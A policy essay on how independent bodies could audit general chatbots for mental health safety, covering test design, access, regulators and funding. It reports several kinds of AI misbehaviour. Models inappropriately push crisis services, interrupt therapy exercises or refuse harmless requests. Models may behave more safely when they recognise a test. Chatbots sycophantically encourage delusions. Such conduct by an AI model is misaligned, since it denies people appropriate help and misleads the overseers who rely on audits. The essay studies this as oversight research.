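A company could try to pass an audit by making its assistant recite a hotline number whenever a user sounds upset. Suhas and colleagues tested whether cautious replies can interfere with treatment. They used 250 moments from simulated prolonged exposure therapy, in which a person with post-traumatic stress disorder recalls the trauma in detail to learn that the distress is bearable. The therapist normally doesn't comfort the patient while they recall the trauma, because comfort can reinforce avoidance.

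Three AI judges scored replies from four models. Three of the models almost always acknowledged the patient's distress but often interrupted the exercise. In one case, a patient was remembering a car crash. The reference reply only asked for a distress rating, whereas Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite told the patient to notice their feet on the floor and to contact emergency services if they could not stay safe. Across the test, the judges flagged 274 replies for bringing up crisis services inappropriately, only two of which came from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

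The researchers also gave the models 146 exercises in which a therapist helps someone challenge an unhelpful thought. They then added signs of serious distress, such as thoughts of self-harm, to 29 ordinary exercises. Sonnet included safety material in its replies to 31% of these, compared with 0.7% of the original exercises. GPT-OSS-20B completed 92% of the original exercises but only 71% of those with added distress.

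The paper attributes the problem to safety training, but the study compared finished models with one another, not the same model before and after that training. No clinician scored the replies. Only six of the 250 exposure scenarios involved imminent risk, and Sonnet's appropriateness score on those six is 0.72 in one table and 0.33 in another. The scoring is also debatable, because Sonnet could lose points for asking about safety after a client mentioned self-harm, which many therapists would want to do.

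The results apply even less directly to a general assistant. Someone who describes a crash to ChatGPT at home may not be in exposure therapy, and a reminder that they are safe could be helpful. A good assistant would respond differently if the user explained that a therapist had set the exercise, and the auditor could test this with pairs of scenarios that are identical except for that explanation.

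Suhas and colleagues propose assessing whether a chatbot follows a recognised therapy, invents clinical claims, stays consistent, handles crises safely and works equally well for different groups. Alder's assistant doesn't claim to follow any therapy, so the first criterion would matter only when a user asked for a recognised therapy. The other four suit a general assistant, but an audit would also need to score unnecessary refusals.

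Companies already measure both kinds of error. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of requests involving clear risk and refused 0.075% of harmless requests on topics such as suicide prevention research. An independent auditor could report the two figures together, so that readers would notice if a company improved one by worsening the other. The auditor would also have to count replies that are not refusals but still fail the person, such as a hotline number followed by an abrupt change of subject.

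### Simulated users and models that recognise a test

Auditors cannot test a possibly dangerous chatbot on suicidal people, so they rely heavily on AI models that play the user. These simulated patients are too alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared the questionnaire answers of 17 models with those of real people who had the same total score. The real people's answers varied 1.5 to 11 times more. On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, models playing depressed patients answered "not at all" to at most 4.5% of questions, compared with 10% to 15% for real people with similar scores.

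Simulated patients tend to have every symptom moderately, while a real patient may be unable to sleep but have no trouble concentrating. A chatbot could therefore do well with simulated patients and still fail someone whose only obvious symptom is sleeplessness. Auditors should give the simulator a real person's pattern of symptoms to put into words, because doing so restored half to two thirds of the missing variation in interviews.

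Asking clinicians whether a simulated conversation looks realistic is a weaker check. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, points out that clinicians may judge the conversations against talk therapy, although people usually write to chatbots much more directly. Vowels and colleagues went further by comparing their simulated patients with 50 real conversations between people and a chatbot. But none of the real users was at risk, so the comparison cannot show whether the simulated suicidal patients were realistic. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which examined ordinary tasks, warns that tests with simulated users may make chatbots look more capable than they are.

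A model may also behave differently if it recognises the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which leading models, when asked, could tell transcripts of tests from those of real use at rates well above chance. It also cites research in which changing a model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, though not always in the same direction. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no sign that the chatbots they tested had recognised the audit, but a model may recognise a test without saying so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

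The auditor can make tests harder to recognise by using ordinary consumer accounts, adding small talk and spelling mistakes, and spreading a conversation over several days. It should also compare the assistant's test replies with its replies to real users in similar situations. If the test replies are markedly safer, the test scores overstate the assistant's safety.

### Updates and publication

An audit result can go out of date within weeks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model, released seven weeks apart. The score for avoiding replies that encourage unhealthy emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976. Results from an audit of the August version would have been badly wrong for the product people were using that autumn.

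Updates can also make a chatbot's responses worse. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that its consumer app gives the model. Another company's app could run the same model without those instructions. An auditor therefore has to test the product as well as the model, whereas most researchers test only the model, through the developer interface.

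Even well-intended instructions to a chatbot need testing. In K-Bench, telling a model to behave therapeutically improved its handling of risk in 24 matched comparisons and worsened it in 37.

Companies do not always announce changes to their chatbots. Flathers and colleagues tested 41 models, and only five came with a dated version that the researchers could be sure would stay the same. An auditor could run a few hundred fixed scenarios every week to detect unannounced changes, and repeat the full audit whenever the results shifted or the company announced a new model, system prompt or memory feature.

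The published report should give the exact chatbot version, test dates, settings and number of distinct scenarios, with separate results for each use and group. Publishing the scenarios is riskier, because companies could train their models to pass them. Vowels and colleagues keep K-Bench's test conversations private for this reason, but outsiders then cannot check whether the cases are fair. VERA-MH is open, so outsiders can check its cases, but companies could also train on them. An auditor could keep its current scenarios secret and publish them after replacing them.

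### What access the auditor needs

Alder would have to give the auditor consumer accounts that behave like everyone else's, including some set up as teenagers'. It would also have to let the auditor run thousands of disturbing conversations without blocking them. The auditor would need advance notice of updates, a record of which model wrote each reply, and continued access to old versions for testing after Alder replaces them. Alder should not be able to see the test conversations.

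The auditor also needs data on real use, because test results mean little unless the auditor knows how common each situation is. Suppose the assistant fails in 1% of short crisis conversations and 10% of long ones. If 5% of real crisis conversations are long, the overall failure rate is 1.45%, but if 40% are long, it is 4.6%. Only Alder can find out what share of them are long.

Real conversations contain some of the most private things people write. Liu and Liu point out that users may take a chatbot's sympathetic manner as a sign that what they say is legally confidential, but the main US health privacy law does not cover most consumer chatbots. Removing names gives limited protection, because a conversation that mentions a divorce, a job and a small town may still identify someone, especially when combined with other data.

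The auditor can answer many questions without reading the conversations. It could write a program that counts long conversations, crises and failures, and have Alder run it on Alder's own servers. Alder would return only totals, leaving out groups so small that they might identify someone. To check that Alder had run the program honestly, the auditor could hold some conversations with the chatbot beforehand, without telling Alder which ones, and see whether the totals included them.

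Someone would still have to read a sample to check that the program was counting the right things. A few vetted clinicians could do this on a secure system that prevents copying. Asking users for permission would respect their privacy better, but those who agreed might differ from those who refused. Maya's brother, who thought his neighbours were watching him, would probably have refused.

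## Who should run the audits

An auditor of general-purpose chatbots needs the legal power to demand access and order changes, clinicians who can judge the replies, and engineers who can test the latest models. It also needs money, independence from the companies, and authority over products whose makers claim no medical purpose. No existing body in the UK, the EU or the US has all of these. *Governance of AI*, a 2024 report by a committee of British MPs, named powers, coordination and resourcing as the factors that would affect how well regulators dealt with AI.

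| Body | Power to demand access and order changes | Authority over products without medical claims | Clinical knowledge | Skill with advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHRA, FDA and EU device authorities | Yes, for devices | Only to check whether they are devices | Strong | Limited |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | None, but it can test them if companies cooperate | Limited | Strong |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | None, but it can test them if companies cooperate | Limited | Strong |
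| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, though companies could dispute its authority over mental health | Limited | Growing |
| Ofcom | Yes, for services under the Online Safety Act | Partial | Limited | Some |
| FTC | Yes, through investigations, settlements and courts | Yes | Limited | Some |

The last two columns are rough judgements based on each body's remit and published work.

### Health regulators

Health regulators already do much of what an audit requires. They employ or consult clinicians, weigh a product's benefits against its harms, and collect reports after it goes on sale. They are also more likely than the other candidates to ask whether a product improves people's health. An AI institute might show that Alder's assistant rarely writes anything dangerous, but a health regulator would also want to know whether people with panic attacks who use it recover sooner or put off seeing a GP.

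Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues would have health regulators run the audits by treating LLMs with therapy-like functions as medical devices. NCPS, a British professional body for counsellors and psychotherapists, made a similar case to the MHRA. It argued that regulation should consider how people use and rely on these systems, since a chatbot that its maker presents as wellbeing support may be someone's main source of emotional help. It also warned that measures of short-term engagement or symptom change can miss wider effects. NCPS's members compete with chatbots for clients, but the surveys of use support its description of how people rely on chatbots.

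The main objection to having a device regulator run the audits is that its authority covers only products with a medical purpose. NCPS was asking for a change from the present approach. If the MHRA audited ChatGPT without first finding that it was a medical device, it could test the public version as any customer can, but it would have no clear power to obtain conversation logs or order a change. If it claimed that power, OpenAI could challenge it in court, which might delay the audit for years.

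Health regulators would also have to work much faster. HTN reported that Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026 that medical regulation assumes products take a long time to develop, which AI does not. In the National Commission's research, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance. An agency that reviews a product once before sale would need a different kind of team to test it every week.

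The Commission proposed a "shared-responsibility model", in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have duties. Contracts between the manufacturer and the provider would set out who controls which risks. This suits a hospital buying software, but someone who confides in ChatGPT at home has no provider to negotiate a contract or notice a fault, so the provider's duties would fall to the company or the regulator.

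The FDA has the same legal limit, although it can consider more evidence of a company's intentions. It has also lost staff. In 2025, the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. In the EU, 27 national device authorities would have to share one audit or run competing ones. Health regulators have the strongest claim to audit health modes such as ChatGPT Health, which their makers at least offer for health, and a much weaker claim to audit the rest of an assistant.

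### AI institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested advanced models since November 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before companies released their models. AI safety non-profits around the world use its testing tools. It has also recruited specialists into government, even though private companies pay more.

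The AI Security Institute's remit covers "domains critical to national security and public safety", according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Mental health could come under public safety, and the institute has done some relevant work. It ran a survey on emotional support from AI and studied a Reddit community for users of the companion app Character.AI, where negative posts rose sharply whenever the service went down. Some users described withdrawal symptoms or changes in their behaviour.

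That study suggests that some people become dependent on a chatbot, but it doesn't show how many, because people who post about an outage are probably among the most attached. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute also published RealityTest, a benchmark that tests, in five languages and in text and speech, whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. At least one researcher at the institute has worked with psychiatrists in Oxford on chatbots and mental health. The institute could build an audit on this work, but measuring attachment and honesty is different from judging a reply to someone who has stopped taking antipsychotic medication.

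The institute has no legal power over companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, states that the institute "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, hear about incidents or get a company to act when they disagree about a risk. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that its access to unreleased models has been under threat.

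This matters less for a mental health audit than for tests of weapons knowledge, because an auditor can learn a great deal from the public product. But the institute would still need Alder's cooperation to obtain logs and old model versions. It would also be poorly placed to publish harsh findings, because a company embarrassed by a report on suicidal users might stop sharing its unreleased models, and Britain's security tests would suffer.

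Mental health is not among the British government's current priorities for the institute either. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on cyberattacks, autonomous AI agents and the reporting of serious incidents. The plan most relevant to a mental health audit is to support AI verification, which means checking companies' claims about how they developed and tested their systems. A verifier could, for example, check OpenAI's figures on how often its models' replies meet the company's own standards. The government has promised details in the coming months.

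The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also relies on voluntary agreements. In June 2025, the Commerce Department gave the centre its present name and told it to concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and standards but does not enforce them. The centre could therefore help write a test for delusions but could not require a company to take it.

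The EU AI Office is the only one of the three with statutory powers to evaluate models and penalise their makers. It can appoint outside experts, so it could make up for its lack of clinicians. But it might be unable to use its strongest powers, because there is a dispute over whether harm to mental health is a "systemic risk" under the AI Act.

These bodies could share the work between countries. Ten other countries have set up similar organisations, and in May 2026 the British institute agreed with its Australian counterpart to collaborate on evaluation methods and share findings. Countries could use the same core scenarios, but each would have to adapt them to its own crisis services and the ways its people express distress.

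### Proposals for new bodies

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for controls on advanced AI, proposes making the AI Security Institute an independent regulator. It would be under the government's technology department, with authority to set and enforce safety standards for the most advanced models. This would give the institute the legal power it lacks while keeping its engineers. But ControlAI designed its proposal around the dangers of highly capable AI, and a regulator with that mission might give little priority to auditing everyday mental health conversations.

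The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* favours strengthening the regulators that already cover each sector, partly by giving them more money, though it says Britain may eventually need a new regulator for safety problems specific to advanced AI that cut across sectors. Sycophancy is arguably such a problem, since the same tendency can make an assistant praise a hopeless business plan and endorse a delusion. The new regulator might then deal with sycophancy itself, while a health regulator dealt with its effects on patients.

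Andrew Tutt, an American lawyer, argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) for a federal agency that could set standards for algorithms and keep some off the market until trials proved them safe and effective. Such an agency could act without first finding that an assistant had a medical purpose, but it would still have to decide what the assistant should be effective at. Alder would face the same difficulty if it sought approval as a medical device.

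David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel (2024) argue in *The Regulation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* that regulators should treat generative AI in medicine more like a clinician than a device, with tests of competence, supervision and continuing assessment. A body that did this would resemble a medical licensing board and be the closest of these designs to a dedicated digital health regulator. This approach suits a chatbot whose abilities are broad and keep changing. But the proposal concerns clinical AI, and the maker of a general assistant could say that it never sought approval for its product to practise medicine. Patel, who once led the FDA's work on digital health, had moved to Google by the time the paper appeared.

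In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators, from which companies would have to buy oversight. For example, a government might limit how often a chatbot may encourage delusions, and the regulators would compete to find better ways of measuring how often this happens. Competition could also reward the most lenient regulator, so the government would have to check the regulators' work and withdraw licences from those that fall short. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to buy this oversight.

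The original version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have encouraged developers to use private certifiers by letting them use a certificate as a defence in personal injury lawsuits. The bill did not pass that year. Under such a law, a family like Maya's could have found it harder to win compensation because an auditor had approved the assistant that harmed her brother. An audit that protects a company in court has to be much more reliable than one that only informs the public.

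Liu and Liu propose certification but do not specify a new agency. Whether a system needs a certificate would depend on what it can demonstrably do, rather than on what its maker claims. Requirements would be stricter the more severe and urgent the possible harm is, the harder it would be to reverse, the more readily users could act on the advice, and the more people use the product. Regulators would set minimum standards for handling crises, and insurers could refuse to pay for products that did not meet them.

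Liu and Liu's framework is for systems that hold sustained conversations about health, which they distinguish from general-purpose chatbots. But a test based on capabilities would be hard to confine to those systems, because ChatGPT can do most of the same things. Liu and Liu also acknowledge that parts of their framework are conceptual and untested in practice.

Some proposals call for audits but don't specify who would run them. Electronic Specifier's *Four in five young people in the UK* reports on a study of AI companions that called for mandatory suicide and self-harm protocols with independent audits. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the UK's framework, and suggests a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Such a duty could apply to Alder whatever it claimed about its product,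 and would give an auditor something definite to check.

### Dividing the work

Existing bodies could also split the audit between them. No organisation appears to have proposed the following arrangement for Britain, but it would use each body for what it does best:

1. NICE and the MHRA write the clinical standard with people who have had mental health problems. They decide, for example, that an assistant may encourage a user's delusion in no more than 1% of test conversations.
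2. The AI Security Institute runs 3,000 different conversations with Alder's assistant and finds 90 failures, or 3%. The range of uncertainty is roughly 2.4% to 3.7%, so the assistant has clearly missed the standard.
3. Ofcom gives Alder four weeks to correct the fault and can fine the company if it does not.
4. The institute tests the corrected version with new conversations, and Ofcom publishes both results.

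Setting the 1% limit would be a political decision as well as a clinical one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society should accept. Ministers would therefore have to approve the limit, after hearing from clinicians what it would mean for patients.

Step 3 would need a new law, because the Online Safety Act gives Ofcom little power over bad mental health advice to adults. The act does let Ofcom require a report from a skilled person. If the institute could fill that role, its tests would have legal force without the institute becoming a regulator, but only on matters the act covers.

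The EU and the US could divide the work in the same way. In the EU, the AI Office could run the tests with clinicians from the expert panels that already advise on high-risk medical devices. In the US, the standards centre could develop the method and the FDA could advise on the clinical standard. The FTC could then require regular audits in a settlement with a company. The US version would need the least new law, but it would bind only companies that the FTC had investigated, and only while the settlement lasted.

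Britain has some experience of sharing this kind of work. The MHRA and NICE have collaborated on digital mental health since 2023, with money from Wellcome, a health research charity. The programme has produced research on how people report harm and guidance for manufacturers. This year the MHRA also published advice for the public on five things to check when choosing a product, including the claims made for it and the supporting evidence.

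In the new mental health Airlock, the MHRA wants to learn how to assess the technologies as a regulator. NICE wants to learn how to judge the AI in products it assesses for the NHS, and will use its HTA Lab, where it can try out methods without affecting its live evaluations. Each body still makes its own decisions. The collaboration has gone well enough to expand, but it took three years to reach this stage and has never had to produce a joint verdict on a product. This record is weak evidence that several bodies could test an assistant, agree on the result and order a correction before the next update.

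Singapore offers a faster example. Liao, Lim and colleagues, most of whom work for the country's media and technology regulator, combined testing with expert advice in one team. But this was research, and no company had to change anything as a result.

Sharing the work can also leave nobody in charge. *Governance of AI* warned that overlapping remits could confuse consumers, companies and the regulators themselves. In the MHRA's announcement, the National Commission's deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, said patients had told the commission they wanted clear accountability when AI goes wrong. Maya should not have to work out whether to report her brother's delusions to Ofcom, the MHRA or the institute. One body would need to receive every complaint and answer for the result, even if others did most of the work.

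### Audits that developers already face

Governments have begun to require outside audits of the companies that make the most advanced models. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Reuters reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. That agreement implements voluntary commitments from September.

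The Illinois law resembles California's SB 53, which covers catastrophic risks such as weapons and loss of control. An auditor under the Illinois law would probably check whether a company had followed its own safety framework. A company whose assistant encouraged delusions could pass the audit if its framework did not mention them.

Illinois could bring mental health into these audits by amending its law to name the risk. A company could also add mental health to its framework voluntarily, which might let the auditor check whether it had kept its promise. The White House agreement is easier to change because it is voluntary, and the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The companies could ask their auditors to cover mental health from the start. But an audit of internal controls examines procedures, so someone would still have to test the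 chatbots' replies. Companies could also withdraw from the agreement.

California's Adam's Law is a better starting point for Americans because its independent audits already cover how chatbots treat vulnerable people. Legislators could extend the audits from children to adults. The reports are now confidential, so legislators would also have to make them public if they wanted users to benefit directly.

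The audit duty that comes closest to covering an assistant's effect on adults' mental health is in the EU's Digital Services Act, not its AI Act. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the risks arising from the design or functioning of their services, including "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being". At least once a year, an independent auditor must check whether the company has met its duties. The company must publish the auditor's report, though it may remove confidential information.

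These rules cover ChatGPT because it has been designated a very large search engine, and they start to apply four months after the Commission notifies OpenAI. They would apply even if OpenAI did not accept that ChatGPT is a medical device, or that harm to mental health is a systemic risk under the AI Act. OpenAI could still argue that its duties as a search engine do not extend to conversations in which ChatGPT never searches the web. The Digital Services Act also leaves the initial assessment to the company, and an auditor might accept a well-documented process without holding any test conversations. The Commission could address that by telling auditors what evidence it expects on suicidal, deluded and dependent users. That would be a smaller step than creating a new regulator, but it would not help with assistants too small to be designated.

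### Who pays and who chooses the auditor

A proper audit would cost far more than the studies academics have run so far, but little per person protected. If an audit of ChatGPT cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), that would be about one cent a year for each of its 900 million weekly users. Keeping the auditor independent of the companies that fund it is a harder problem than the cost.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit,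 and the plants reduced their pollution.

A mental health audit could copy most of that design. Every large AI company would pay into a fund according to its number of users, the regulator would assign the auditors, and another team would repeat a sample of the tests. Repeat tests would be less conclusive than they are for chimney smoke, because clinicians may disagree in good faith about the same reply.

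Europe's device rules show the danger of letting companies choose their auditors. These auditors, called notified bodies, are mostly private firms that manufacturers select and pay. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. PIP hid this from the inspectors, who announced their visits and did not test the implants. EU law now requires unannounced visits. The equivalent for a chatbot is testing through ordinary accounts that the company can't identify.

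The Digital Services Act lets companies hire their own auditors but restricts the choice. An auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, audit it for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The Commission also charges large platforms and search engines a fee for supervising them, capped at 0.05% of annual net income. A company that makes a loss therefore pays nothing, which is a poor rule for an industry that often spends more than it earns. A charge based on the number of users would avoid this problem.

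Public bodies are not automatically independent either. Industry fees supply nearly half of the FDA's budget. Google and Microsoft had representatives on Britain's National Commission, according to HTN's *National commission launched to tackle regulatory challenges and accelerate NHS use* (2025). Their knowledge was useful to the commission, but both companies make general assistants and had an interest in where it drew the boundaries of regulation.

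Officials and advisers can also move to the companies. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, discusses Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had accepted a senior role at Anthropic but intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this a "clear conflict of interest" and asked the government what safeguards it had put in place. The case does not involve a testing body, but an auditor would recruit from the same small group of specialists. Banning anyone with industry experience would leave the auditor short of skilled staff. It would do better to disclose such ties, bar staff from auditing their former employers and impose a waiting period before they join a company they have audited.

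A charity funds the MHRA's mental health programme, so the programme does not depend on AI companies. That suits a project with an end date, but a permanent audit needs funding that does not depend on a charity's priorities or on ministers' willingness to upset a large investor.

### The case against a sector audit

Some people doubt that governments need to check new products this way at all. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that society should normally let people try new technologies and deal with any harm afterwards, through the courts, market pressure and existing law. He was writing about technology in general, but Reason makes part of the same case for chatbots, pointing out that Anthropic already works with ThroughLine, a crisis support organisation, on how Claude handles sensitive conversations.

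Some evidence supports this view. Chatbots' first replies to suicidal users improved between 2025 and September 2026, although no law required a mental health audit. Independent researchers already publish comparisons such as K-Bench. Governments could simply give these researchers more money and let customers and companies respond to the results.

Companies have the strongest reason to fix faults that journalists and customers can see, such as a missing crisis line, which is easy to spot in a screenshot. Sycophancy is harder to see and may even attract customers. Someone whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged may be among its most loyal users. Researchers could reveal more of these faults, but they cannot establish how common the faults are without access to real conversations.

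The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that lawsuits have an advantage over regulation when companies understand the risks better than regulators do, and that lawsuits cost little when nobody is hurt. Regulation has the advantage when companies could not pay for the harm they cause or would often escape being sued.

Liability partly suits general assistants, because OpenAI understands its product better than any regulator does and the largest companies could pay substantial damages. But many of the people these companies harm will never sue, because the cause is hard to prove and someone who slowly becomes isolated may never blame the chatbot. This is the best reason to have an audit as well as liability.

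An audit would also make competition and lawsuits work better. Clinics and employers could compare products before recommending one. If an auditor had told Alder in March that its assistant encouraged delusions in long conversations, and Maya's brother fell ill in June, his lawyer could show that the company already knew about the problem.
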